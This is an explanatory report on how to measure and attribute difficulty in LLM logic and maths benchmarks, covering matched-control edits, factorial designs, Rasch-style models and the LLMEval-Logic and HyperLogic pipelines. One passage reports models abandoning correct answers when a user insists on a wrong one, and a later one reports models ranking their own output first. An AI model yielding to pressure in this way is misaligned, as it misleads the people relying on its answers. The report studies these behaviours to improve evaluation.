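Conflicts didn't predict difficulty for any of the three models, since accuracy didn't rise from the first row to the last. Two models did better on ladders than on expanders, but Llama 4 did much worse, and the average gap was only 1.7 points. Random problems were easiest for the logic solver but hardest for two of the models.

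The test is less decisive than a 51-fold difference would imply, because the number of conflicts for the two networks differed by up to that factor only at about 60 variables. Verma tested the models on problems with 12 to 30 variables, and at 12 to 24 the factor was about 3.5. The models also only had to answer "solvable" or "unsolvable", and the two Llama models got at least 92% of a set of solvable problems right, so their low scores on unsolvable ones may partly reflect a tendency to answer "solvable". Still, the results are enough to show that we can't assume a problem is hard for a model because it is hard for a logic solver.

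In a further experiment, Verma renumbered the variables and shuffled the conditions in five unsolvable problems, making 15 new versions of each. These changes can't affect the length of the shortest proof. Llama 3.3's accuracy fell from 100% to about 7%, while Llama 4's was near zero before and after. No measure computed from the logic alone could have predicted the drop, since the logic was the same.

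Proof length is also hard to use because the shortest proof is often unknown. We can measure the proofs that models write instead, but their length is partly a result of failure. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that success was strongly related to proof length, and that correct proofs were generally short. But several models wrote very long incorrect proofs, including one of 2,045 lines, so a long proof may show only that the model could not find a correct one. Problem size was also strongly related to success, and it can be measured before any model tries the problem.

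All these measures except the last apply most naturally to a whole puzzle, whereas benchmarks score individual questions, and questions about the same puzzle can require very different amounts of reasoning. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* contains twelve pairs of questions, and the two questions in each pair share a grid puzzle and its clues. One question is about a fact that a single clue states. In the largest puzzles, refuting a chosen wrong answer to the other question takes at least 16 clues. These puzzles have 32 or 33 clues, and their seven houses and seven attributes give about 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> combinations.

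In the experiment, a user insisted on the wrong answer for three turns after the model's first reply. With reasoning switched off, all eight models gave in more often on the question that needed more clues, by 7 to 43 points. The puzzle was the same, so neither its size nor its length can explain the gap. This is encouraging for core size as a measure, but the experiment measures how often models yield under pressure, not how often they answer correctly.

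With maximum reasoning, most of the difficulty disappeared. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 24.4% of the harder questions without reasoning and 98.1% with it, and Claude Sonnet 5 went from 69.9% to 100%. Claude's figure excludes replies that exceeded the 64,000-token limit, mostly on the largest puzzles and systems of equations. A larger core may therefore require more computation from a strong model without causing it to answer incorrectly.

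Core size also measures the work needed to reject a proposed answer, which can be far less than the work needed to find the right one. For example, the same benchmark includes systems of eight simultaneous equations. A solver can refute a wrong solution by substituting it into one of the equations, but has to work through the whole system to find the right solution. GPT-5.6 Luna solved none of the systems of equations without reasoning.

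For a question with a short, closed list of answers, a benchmark maker can narrow this gap by finding the core for every wrong answer. In the question "Who opened the archive if Cara was in the building?", rejecting Ana requires B1, B2 and the roster line. Rejecting Ben instead requires the late-renewal rule and the rules about valid passes. A solver who reaches "Cara" by elimination must reject both Ana and Ben.

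## How can an experiment isolate the effect of one edit on models?

A logic solver can identify the statements an answer depends on, but measuring how an edit affects models requires an experiment. If each hardened question has several edits, comparing models' scores on the original and hardened questions doesn't isolate the effect of any one of them, and grouping the scores by edit afterwards doesn't help much.

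### Scores sorted by edit

A question in HyperLogic-Hard can carry several hardening strategies at once. Zhang and colleagues gave its 100 questions to seven models that could write and run code, with or without a software library for modelling logic problems. For each strategy, they averaged accuracy over all the questions that carry it. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Strategy | Without library | With library |
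|---|---|---|
| Branching | 35.8 | 38.6 |
| Global coupling (three forms, each with the same scores) | 35.8 | 38.6 |
| Distractor premise | 37.5 | 40.5 |
| Identity-type cycle | 57.1 | 52.4 |
| Minimal explanation core | 15.3 | 15.3 |

The three forms of global coupling are a quota on how many people or conditions qualify, a quota on how many statements are true, and a rule that amounts must add up to a fixed total.

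Four different edits are unlikely to produce identical scores in both columns by chance, so the same questions probably include all four. Over the whole benchmark, the seven models average 35.6% without the library and 38.4% with it. The branching row is close to these averages, apparently because nearly every question includes branching. Measuring the effect of branching would require comparable questions without it, and there are hardly any.

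The other rows don't measure single effects either. Accuracy is slightly above average on questions with distractors, but those questions may differ from the rest in other ways, so the distractors didn't necessarily make them easier. Some rows may also depend on very few questions. Each question gets 21 attempts per column (seven models, three runs each). The scores for identity-type cycles, in which characters make claims about who is a liar, equal 12 and 11 out of 21, so a single question could have produced them.

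The low score for minimal explanation cores is more striking. These questions ask the solver to find a minimal set of rules that together cause a contradiction. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models struggle to trace how the rules do this, and they may be right. But if the questions also include branching and quotas, the score reflects the combined effect of all three.

### One item in several versions

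In a better design, the researcher writes versions of one item that differ only in the edit under test, gives every version to the same model, and compares the results item by item. One version should be a matched control, with a harmless edit of the same length and surface form.

In the archive item, the distractor edit adds two sentences, one about Ben's pass being renewed at 10 pm and one excluding late renewals. A control could add these instead:

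> Cleanings logged after 9 pm do not count for that evening. A later entry in the log shows that Ben's locker was cleaned at 10 pm.

The name, the time and the log all remain, but no rule about opening the archive mentions lockers, so the solver has nothing to reject. GSM-Filler similarly put a distractor's number into a harmless clause.

In an invented example, a model answers 100 items in three versions. It gets 90 of the originals right, 86 with the filler and 74 with the distractor. Its score drops 16 points with the distractor and 4 with the filler, so 12 of the 16 points go beyond the filler effect.

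To judge whether 12 points could be chance, the researcher needs to know which items changed. The invented results might break down like this:

| | Distractor version right | Distractor version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Filler version right** | 70 | 16 |
| **Filler version wrong** | 4 | 10 |

The 80 items with the same result in both versions don't favour either one. If the distractor were no harder than the filler, each of the other 20 items would be equally likely to favour either version, and a split at least as uneven as 16 to 4 would happen about 1.2% of the time. The paired comparison also reduces the standard error of the 12-point difference to 4.3 points, compared with 5.6 if each version had used a separate set of items.

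Each edit needs its own control. For coupled branches, the control could leave the same number of facts open, such as whether a corridor light is on, without linking them to the rest of the question. For an alias, the control could use the unfamiliar phrase throughout the question.

### Edits that keep or break the solution method

For *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), twelve doctoral students wrote two new versions of each of 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a set of American school competition problems. The simple edit, which serves as the control, leaves the original solution method usable, while the hard edit makes it fail. Both edits change as little text as possible, and both change the answer, so repeating a remembered answer doesn't work.

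In one problem, ten people sit at a round table and three of them, chosen at random, give presentations. The original asks for the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. The hard version specifies the order of the presenters and requires the first to sit next to the second and the second next to the third. The second presenter must therefore sit between the other two, which lowers the probability to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12.

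These are the scores of some of the 18 models, in percent:

| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |
| MetaMath 13B | 21.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

For most of these models, the simple edit had little effect and the hard edit had a large one. MetaMath, however, lost 15 points on the hard version and nearly 14 on the simple version, so breaking the solution method explains very little of its drop. Without the simple version as a control, the whole drop could have been attributed to the broken method.

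The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of breaking the old method. Huang and colleagues also asked for hard versions that need deeper mathematics, so a model could notice that the old method fails and still be unable to solve the problem. They tried to separate these causes by putting the original problem and its solution in the prompt. Most models gained less than five points overall, because this helped them solve some of the hard versions but also led them to get others wrong that they had previously solved. These new errors are good evidence that the old method misled the models, since they had already shown that they could do the mathematics.

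Even an edit that keeps the solution method can greatly reduce accuracy. In *VeRA*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model turn competition problems into programs that generate new versions with the same computation. On the 30 problems from AIME 2024, a well-known American contest, the average accuracy of 16 models fell from 84.5% to 70.3%. Average accuracy hardly changed on two other benchmarks, one easy and one hard but less widely circulated. Cheng and colleagues attribute the AIME drop to the models' familiarity with the published problems.

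They also made hardened versions of 14 of the AIME problems by changing the computation and keeping the version of each that a judge model ranked hardest. Accuracy on these fell from 84.9% to 58.6%, a drop of 26 points. The two experiments used different sets of problems, so one can't simply subtract the earlier 14 points from these 26. But replacing familiar problems could account for a large part of the drop, and testing a fresh version of each of the same 14 problems would show how much.

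### Repeated runs

A model may answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. When Huang and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the hard version of the seating problem 20 times, it answered correctly half the time. With only one run per version, an edit to an item like this could appear to lower accuracy, raise it or leave it unchanged.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this prediction noise from data noise, which arises because a benchmark contains only a sample of the questions it could have contained. The two add up:

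total variance = data variance + prediction variance.

Averaging over more runs reduces only the second term. Pairing helps with the first, because the variance of a difference between scores *A* and *B* is

Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*),

and the covariance is large when the same questions are hard in both conditions.

Wang illustrates the gain with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. When two models score around 50%, comparing a single unpaired run of each can detect only differences of about 11 points or more at the usual 5% significance level. Pairing lowers this minimum to 8 points, and pairing with averaged runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang compares two models on one set of questions, but the same arithmetic applies to one model on two versions of each question.

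Ten runs of one item count as one item, so the researcher should average the runs for each version and then test the differences across items. Sub-questions that share a background text aren't independent of each other. For these, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for clustered standard errors, which treat each group of related questions as a unit.

The right unit of analysis also depends on the conclusion. Cheng and colleagues calculate their confidence intervals from the differences for their 16 models. These intervals show how consistently the drop occurs across models, but not how much it would change with a different set of 30 problems.

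### Eight versions for three edits

In a factorial design, three edits, each present or absent, give 2<sup>3</sup> = 8 versions of an item. Replacing each absent edit with a matched filler keeps all eight versions about the same length. The researcher can then compare four pairs of versions that differ only in whether they contain the distractor.

The pairs also show interactions, where the effect of one edit depends on another. Suppose the distractor lowers scores by 12 points without the alias and 20 with it. The interaction is then 8 points, and no single number describes the distractor's effect. An alias could also weaken the distractor. If the log called Ben "the holder of pass 2", a solver who failed to resolve the alias might not recognize the renewal as Ben's, and so might not be tempted by it.

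Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?*, found a large interaction between a structural edit and rewriting. They paired programming problems that have a known fast algorithm with similar problems that are NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows a fast algorithm that works in every case. An example is colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points match, which is easy to decide for two colours but NP-complete for three. A language model then rewrote the problems to disguise their type while keeping their answers. These are the accuracies, in percent:

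| Problem type | Before rewriting | After rewriting | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast algorithm known | 86.0 | 56.4 | 29.6 |
| NP-complete | 61.4 | 41.9 | 19.5 |

The structural edit alone lowered accuracy by 24.6 points, and the rewriting alone lowered it by 29.6. If these effects added up, accuracy with both edits would have been about 32%, but it was 42%. A benchmark maker who measured each edit separately and added the results would therefore have overestimated their combined effect.

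A factorial design only works if each edit appears equally often with and without the others. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) introduced errors into models' written reasoning to see whether the errors carried through to the answer. Originally, numerical errors appeared only in easy school problems, so error type was correlated with difficulty. As a result, the variation attributed to error type was more than three times as large when difficulty entered the calculation first.

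Even with a balanced design, one setting can change two things. *CogniLoad* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2025) generated puzzles in which a series of statements changes people's attributes, such as the colour of their socks, and the solver has to work out one person's final state. It independently varied the puzzle's complexity, the number of statements, and the share of statements that affect this person. The rest are distractors, so if the number of statements is fixed, raising that share both adds relevant statements and removes distractors.

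Most of the 22 models did worst when about 25 to 50% of the statements were relevant, and better at both extremes. The total was fixed at 100 statements, so puzzles with more distractors had fewer changes to follow. A puzzle that was 5% relevant had 95 distractors but only five changes, so the better scores there don't show that adding distractors eventually helps. Measuring distraction alone would require holding the number of relevant statements constant and replacing the distractors with neutral text.

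### Difficulty as a sum of features

Educational testing has a standard model for estimating how much each feature of an item adds to its difficulty. It expresses accuracy *p* as log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which are 0 at 50%, positive above that and negative below. In the Rasch model, the log-odds that person *v* answers item *i* correctly are the person's ability minus the item's difficulty:

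ln(*p*<sub>*vi*</sub> / (1 − *p*<sub>*vi*</sub>)) = *θ*<sub>*v*</sub> − *β*<sub>*i*</sub>.

Fischer's linear logistic test model adds the assumption that difficulty is a weighted sum. As Baghaei and Hohensinn (2017), in *A Method of Q-Matrix Validation for the Linear Logistic Test Model*, set it out,

*β*<sub>*i*</sub> = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *q*<sub>*ij*</sub> *η*<sub>*j*</sub> + *c*,

where *η*<sub>*j*</sub> is the difficulty that feature *j* contributes, *q*<sub>*ij*</sub> is how much of that feature item *i* has, and *c* is a constant. For hardened items, the features would be the distractor, the branches and the alias, with *q* equal to 1 if the edit is present and 0 if not. Text length can be a feature too, and an interaction is an extra feature that equals 1 only when both edits are present.

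In the invented example, 90% is 2.20 on the log-odds scale and 74% is 1.05, so the distractor version is harder by 1.15. The filler accounts for 0.38 of this. That is a third of the total, although it was only a quarter of the points lost. If the shift of 1.15 is the same for every solver, the loss in points depends heavily on where the solver starts:

| Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Points lost |
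|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 2 |
| 90% | 74% | 16 |
| 50% | 24% | 26 |
| 10% | 3% | 7 |

Raw point losses are misleading when models differ in ability. The edit made the item harder by the same amount for the solvers in the first and third rows, but their point losses might suggest that the stronger solver is much better at handling distractors.

The choice of scale can reverse a comparison. Between the simple and hard versions in *MATH-Perturb*, GPT-4o had the larger drop in accuracy (23 percentage points, against 16 for o1-mini), but o1-mini had the larger drop in log-odds (1.65, against 0.92). The log-odds figure for o1-mini is imprecise because it got only 14 of the simple versions wrong. The interaction that Sayeedi and colleagues found also appears in log-odds, where rewriting lowered performance by about 1.56 on the problems with a known fast algorithm and 0.79 on the NP-complete ones.

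A relative drop can also look large when only a few answers have changed. *RIDE* (2025), which uses estimated difficulty to steer the rewriting of competition problems, reports an average relative drop of 21.7%. One small model went from five correct answers (16.7%) to one (3.3%) on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a relative drop of 80%.

Fischer's model needs checking before anyone relies on its estimates. According to Baghaei and Hohensinn, the usual statistical test almost always rejects it, so researchers instead look at how well the predicted difficulties correlate with the measured ones. That correlation can be high by chance. Randomly assigning features to the items of two language tests still gave average correlations of 0.50 to 0.55. Baghaei and Hohensinn suggest that the real features should produce a higher correlation than 95% of random ones. On a reading test, the real features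 gave a correlation of 0.72, which fell just short of that threshold.

*Evaluating an Automated Number Series Item Generator Using Linear Logistic Test Models* found that a linear logistic test model fitted significantly better with an error term for difficulty that the item features did not explain. With paired versions, each item can have its own baseline difficulty, so the features only need to explain how much the edits change it.

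### Item response models for language models

Researchers now use item response models, of which the Rasch model is the simplest, on AI benchmarks. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) estimated the difficulty of all 14,042 questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, from the answers of 1,000 AI models. Estimates from two random halves of the AI models were almost the same, with a correlation of 0.99. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) estimated difficulty from up to 32 attempts by each AI model at each question.

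*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) explains that an item is most informative when its difficulty is close to the model's ability, so that the model succeeds about half the time. Testing an edit on items that a model always solves therefore reveals little, even if the edit makes them much harder.

These three studies estimate the difficulty of whole items. Kaiser and colleagues come closer to Fischer's approach, because they fit a logistic model with a coefficient for each puzzle feature. For GPT-5, doubling the number of statements lowers the log-odds of a correct answer by about 1.5, more than the invented distractor did. They fit a separate regression for each language model and leave interactions to future work. Some of the length effect also comes from the test's limit of 32,000 tokens for input and output together, which Gemini 2.5 Pro exceeded on 268 of the 350 longest puzzles.

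The features should include the number of tasks in an item. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) point out in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that getting ten simple additions all right is much harder than getting one right, even though the arithmetic is no more demanding. They rate this "volume" separately from logical reasoning, using written scales that a language model can apply to any item. If a hardened version rates higher only on volume, the edit probably added work without making the reasoning harder.

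A single coefficient per edit may also be wrong for some models. *PetriBench* (2026) varied the number of distractors and the depth of reasoning required in puzzles about systems that change step by step. On one task, extra distractors had a much larger effect on Gemini 3.8 Flash than on GPT-5.6 Sol. A benchmark maker should therefore estimate each edit's effect on each model before averaging across models.

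### Reasoning traces and token counts

A model's written reasoning sometimes shows where a solution went wrong, which accuracy can't. In the archive item, a researcher can check whether the reasoning mentions Ben's renewal and, if so, whether it cites the late-renewal rule or disregards the entry without giving a reason. In some LogiHard traces, models identified correct options but then left them out of their answers. Huang and colleagues compared solutions to the hard problems with solutions to the easier versions and estimated that 40% of o1-mini's errors came from memorized methods or assumptions, though this figure is rough because they sampled only 20 errors.

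Token counts are easier to collect but harder to interpret. On HyperLogic-Base, GLM-5.3 used a median of 52,700 reasoning tokens per item and got 45.6% right, while Claude Opus 5 used 16,100 and got 74.2%. Some of the extra length was repetition, since GLM-5.3 wrote an estimated 6,800 tokens on average after its first complete draft of the answers.

The relationship between trace length and correctness also differs between models on items of similar difficulty. On the hardest third of the items, Claude's median trace was 73,400 tokens when its answer was right and 9,500 when it was wrong. For ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro, the median was 11,900 when right and 26,400 when wrong. A long trace can therefore come from a model working through all the cases or from one making no progress toward the answer.

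Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, tested whether reasoning length tracks how much computation a problem needs. They trained a small model from scratch on mazes and the steps a standard search algorithm takes to solve them, so they knew how much work each maze required. The length of the model's reasoning matched the required work fairly well on mazes like those in its training data, but not on mazes of a very different kind. On grids with no walls, it sometimes kept writing up to its limit of 32,000 tokens, and it found a valid path in only five of 100. Large reasoning models may behave differently, but a hardened item is likely to look less familiar than the original, so unfamiliarity alone could lengthen the reasoning.

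By contrast, *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) found that GPT-5.2's token use grew in proportion to problem size on tasks that theory predicts need more reasoning as they grow. On tasks that theory predicts are easy, token use was far lower and often levelled off. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) also found that harder puzzles led to more tokens, but token count was essentially uncorrelated (−0.05) with the paper's measure of how efficiently the reasoning progressed.

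Token counts are most useful for comparing an edited item with its matched control in the same model. If the distractor version takes more tokens than the filler version, the model is probably using the extra tokens to process the distractor. It could be applying the defeating rule or repeatedly returning to a sentence whose relevance it can't determine, and a researcher would have to read the traces to find out which.

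## What happened when an automated pipeline applied these edits?

*LLMEval-Logic* (May 2026) and its rewritten successor, *HyperLogic*, used language-model agents to apply these edits to logic questions that people had written. Models scored much lower on the hardened items, but the pipelines had changed the scoring as well as the reasoning. An item that started with one question usually ended up with about five, and a model had to get all of them right.

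### How LLMEval-Logic hardened an item

A separate agent handled each stage of the work, always a language model with its own prompt:

1. The decider planned the edits and later turned criticisms into instructions for repair.
2. One proposer rewrote the background text, and another wrote the questions.
3. The reviewer judged the design before there were any answers.
4. Several models answered the questions, with two to four sentences of reasoning for each, and an adjudicator decided on the reference answers.
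5. The verifier checked the answers and the reasoning, and could overrule the reviewer.

The adjudicator was instructed not to use simple majority voting. If the candidate answers agreed, it kept the shared answer unless that answer clearly contradicted the text, and if they differed, it chose the one it considered correct or worked out its own.

The decider could plan six kinds of edit: branching conditions, distractors, aliases, counterfactual questions, set outputs and explicit uncertainty. A set output replaces a simple answer with a fuller one, such as a list of every possible case, a count, or the set of people who could satisfy a condition.

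Explicit uncertainty means that the text gives a reason why a fact is unsettled. In the archive item, the reason could be that the door sensor was broken at 9 pm, so nobody knows whether Cara was in the building. The intended mistake is to treat the missing record as proof that she was out. The prompts call for at least two questions that depend on the same uncertain fact, one about the fact itself ("Was Cara necessarily in the building?") and another about something it affects ("Who could have opened the archive?").

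### What the checks caught

Of the 254 items that entered the workflow, 224 finished. Of those, 200 (89.3%) needed at least one rewrite, and 130 (58.0%) went back for repair after passing the first review. The final hard set has 190 items, so at least 34 of the finished items were left out.

First drafts therefore rarely met the pipeline's own standard, and the reviewer's approval was not a reliable sign that an item was ready. The 58.0% may include well-designed questions, because the verifier could also return an item for a wrong answer or weak reasoning.

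The verifier also checked the answers for shortcuts, which the reviewer could not do. It was prompted to look for reasoning that ignored important clues, adjusted the original answer instead of recomputing it for a counterfactual question, or stopped before finding every case. This check is sensible, but a few sentences of justification may leave out how a model reached its answer.

The repair prompts repeatedly instruct the agents to rewrite, split or delete a criticised question rather than add a new one alongside it, which suggests that the agents often added questions instead. An extra question leaves the weak one in place but still lowers item accuracy, because it gives the model another chance to fail.

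### The fall from 74.0% to 37.5%

LLMEval, the team that publishes the benchmark, highlighted four results when it released the data. Each is a percentage averaged over three runs. "Base" is a set of 246 single-question items, and "Hard" is the set of 190 hardened items.

| Model | Base items | Hard items | Hard, single questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.0 | 37.5 | 76.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.7 | 36.7 | 76.6 |
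| Claude Opus 4.6, no extended reasoning | 69.0 | 36.0 | 74.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 71.8 | 32.6 | 68.4 |

The team concluded from the best score of 37.5% that reasoning still has plenty of room to improve. Gemini 3.1 Pro's item accuracy halved between Base and Hard, but its accuracy on single questions rose slightly, from 74.0% to 76.0%. Both versions of Claude gained more than five points on single questions, and only GPT-5.4 Pro's score fell.

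The Hard items contain 938 questions, an average of 4.94 each. If Gemini's errors were independent, it would get every question in an item right about 26% of the time (0.76<sup>4.94</sup>). The actual figure of 37.5% is higher because errors cluster. A model may misread one background text and get several questions about it wrong, but answer every question about another text correctly.

The requirement to get everything right could therefore produce the whole fall, even if the questions in Hard were no harder than those in Base. That doesn't mean that the edits had no effect, because the two sets don't contain matching items. According to LLMEval, the workflow hardened items on which models already had high accuracy. Models would probably have scored above their Base average on the originals of those items, so the edits may have cost them more per question than the table suggests. (Base can't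 contain all the originals in any case, since 254 items entered the workflow and Base has only 246.)

Choosing easy items also causes a small drop in scores between the first and second attempts, even without any edits, because some items will have looked easy only because the models happened to answer them correctly the first time.

Hard also includes yes-or-no questions, such as whether a solution is unique, which are easy to guess. If these make up a large share of Hard, they could keep the single-question score high even if the questions asking for lists and counts were very hard. The fairest comparison would be to run models several times on the originals of the 190 hardened items and report single-question accuracy before and after the edits for each question type.

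The ranking also changed, with GPT-5.4 Pro ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 on Base and behind it on Hard. Claude's lead on Hard was 4.1 points in item accuracy, which is weak evidence because GPT's score had a standard deviation of 4.3 points between runs. On single questions, Claude led by 8.2 points, with standard deviations of 3.1 for GPT and 1.4 for Claude, so GPT does seem to have done worse than Claude on the hardened questions. GPT's lead on Base is less certain, since it was only 3.1 points and Claude's score there had a standard deviation of 3.2.

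### What the successor changed

The reference answers in *LLMEval-Logic* came from models that had to solve the questions, which limits how hard the questions can be. If none of the models can solve a question, it either drops out or gets a wrong reference answer.

*HyperLogic* gets its reference answers from logic solvers, not from the agents that write its items. The agents' workflow has the same planning, writing and review stages, but it ends with the reviewer. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 then separately translate each finished item into variables and constraints, which the solvers use to compute the answers. A human expert, helped by an agent, checks both translations against the text and resolves any disagreements before release.

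Translating an item can be much easier than solving it. A writing agent can write down the rule "an even number of sensors were armed" without working out which combinations satisfy it along with forty other rules. The solvers do that, so the items can be harder than any the writing agents could answer themselves.

A drawback of the new arrangement is that it removes the verifier that looked for shortcuts in finished answers. HyperLogic's later audit mainly checks whether the translations match the text, so most of the checking for shortcuts is left to a reviewer that doesn't see the answers. The planner, the writers and the reviewer also receive the same acceptance criteria, which should make their feedback consistent, but they are all likely to miss anything the criteria leave out.

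HyperLogic started from 228 single-question items, called seeds, written by undergraduates with some training in logic. The first pass produced HyperLogic-Base, which has 195 items and 922 questions. Zhang and colleagues then ran the workflow again on selected Base items, using a harder set of edits, to produce HyperLogic-Hard, which has 100 items with one question each. The background texts average about 3,300 Chinese characters in Base and 8,700 in Hard.

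### From the seeds to HyperLogic-Base

The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs. The last column is the item accuracy expected if each model's errors were independent, with 4.73 questions per item.

| Model | Seeds | Base, single questions | Base items | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.8 | 92.6 | 77.6 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 86.5 | 88.9 | 74.2 | 57 |
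| Kimi K3 | 88.6 | 81.6 | 57.9 | 38 |
| Grok 4.6 | 87.0 | 82.9 | 52.5 | 41 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 83.9 | 81.2 | 51.8 | 37 |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.3 | 67.2 | 45.6 | 15 |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 85.8 | 73.2 | 44.6 | 23 |

*HyperLogic* reports that every model lost at least 12 points between the seeds and Base. The scoring accounts for this loss for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Both answered a slightly larger share of individual questions correctly on Base than on the seeds, as Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 had done in LLMEval-Logic. GPT-5.6 Sol got only one answer wrong in 70% of the items it failed, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 56% of its failed items.

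The other five models did worse on single questions too, by 2.7 to 20.1 points. The edited questions were therefore harder for most of the models, and they separated models that had scored almost the same on the seed questions.

GLM-5.3's loss of 20.1 points has a different explanation. In 99 of its 585 runs, it reached its output limit of 131,000 tokens without giving a usable answer, so every question in those runs counted as wrong. It must have answered roughly 81% of the questions in the remaining runs correctly, about the same as DeepSeek V4 Pro. The unfinished runs were probably on harder items, though, so it might not have kept up that rate had it finished them. Because these runs failed every question in an item at once, they also help explain why its item accuracy is three times what independent errors would produce.

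Running out of space before finishing an answer is a failure, and a harder item may well have caused it. But it differs from finishing an answer that misses a case. If an item's score combines the two, a benchmark maker can learn little from it about which one an edit produced.

### HyperLogic-Hard, with and without tools

Because the items in HyperLogic-Hard have one question each, a low score can't come from failing one question out of five. These are the results in percent:

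| Model | Direct answer | With code | With code and library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.6 | 55.7 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.7 | 40.3 | 45.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 12.0 | 39.3 | 38.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.3 | 26.0 | 20.0 |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 5.0 | 26.0 | 33.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 4.0 | 41.3 | 43.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 3.0 | 20.7 | 31.3 |

GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 92.6% of the single questions in Base and 13.7% of those in Hard. This drop is much stronger evidence that the questions got harder than the drop from the seeds to Base. It doesn't show that any particular edit made them harder, because the texts are also more than two and a half times as long and the answers can be very large. One question about money held in escrow has the answer 55,002. A model that can't run a program is unlikely to reach such a number however well it understands the rules, so the first column partly measures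 how much computation a model can do in writing.

The other two columns, where each model could write and run code for up to three hours, come closer to measuring understanding. All seven models improved, by 16.7 to 40.1 points. Most of their programs were plain Python that tried combinations and discarded those that broke a rule. In the last column, the models could also use the modelling library that the translators had used to produce the reference answers. Five models did better with the library and two did worse.

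DeepSeek V4 Pro's attempts at the money question show how using a library can lead to a wrong answer. The model got 55,002 with plain code and 63,092 with the library. The question protects a frozen amount in each account, but the program that used the library applied this protection only if there had already been a withdrawal. The solver's arithmetic was right, but because the model had given it the wrong rule, it counted thousands of cases that the question forbids.

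Even with both tools, the best model failed 43% of the questions. On most of them, a model has to read 8,700 characters of linked conditions correctly to write the program, and a solver can't help with that.

### Who supplied the answers and who leads

Models from the Gemini, Claude and GPT families supplied the answers for LLMEval-Logic, and the same three families have the highest item accuracy on its Hard set. The two models that translated HyperLogic's items, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, have the two highest scores on HyperLogic-Base. Claude Opus 5 scores 16.3 points higher than the third-placed model.

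Strong models might lead even if they hadn't produced the answers. A benchmark maker will naturally use the best models available to produce the answers, and those models should also do well on the test. GPT-5.6 Sol came first or joint first among three models on five of the seven older logic benchmarks, though mostly by small margins, and it had no part in writing those answer keys.

The pattern is also less uniform than it appears from the rankings. On HyperLogic-Hard with code but no library, Kimi K3 was a point ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. In LLMEval-Logic, Qwen 3.5 Plus gets about 69.9% of single questions right when counterfactual and baseline scores are combined, slightly more than GPT-5.4 Pro's 68.4%. So the third family's place among the leaders depends on counting an item as correct only if every answer in it is right.

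Still, there is good evidence that models can benefit from producing their own tests. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, had seven models generate benchmarks in mathematics and language understanding. They compared each model's score on its own benchmark with its score on one that people had made. Since benchmarks differ in difficulty, they first divided each score by the average score of a group of models on the same benchmark. Self-bias is then

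*B* = (relative score on the model's own benchmark) − (relative score on the human benchmark).

The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. On a benchmark where the average model scores 60%, a self-bias of 0.10 equals 6 points.

To find the cause of the bias, Yuan and colleagues varied one component at a time. In mathematics, the bias was 0.092 when humans wrote the questions and the model under test supplied only the answer key. It was 0.025 when the model chose the questions but not the wording or the key, and 0.021 when it only reworded human questions. The answer key accounts for 67% of the three effects combined in mathematics, and 80% in language understanding. These shares are approximate because the three effects in mathematics add up to more than the overall bias, and because another model replaced human annotators in part of the experiment.

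This happens because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. If it gives a wrong answer when writing the answer key, it will often give the same wrong answer when taking the test, and the grader will mark it correct. A better model that gives the right answer is marked wrong.

*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect in translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote texts for translation and judged all three models' translations. Every model ranked itself first. When an independent measure of translation quality replaced the models' own judgements, the bias shrank by about half for Gemini, a fifth for GPT and more than four fifths for Claude. Both the test texts and the judging therefore contributed to the bias.

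This result is less relevant to logic benchmarks. Judging a translation is partly a matter of taste, whereas HyperLogic's grader only checks whether an answer means the same as the reference. Xu and colleagues also worked mainly with languages such as Bemba and Aymara, in which the models produced repetitive texts with recognisable patterns. HyperLogic's grader, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was also tested on the benchmark but ranked only fifth on Base, so there is no obvious sign that it favoured its own answers.

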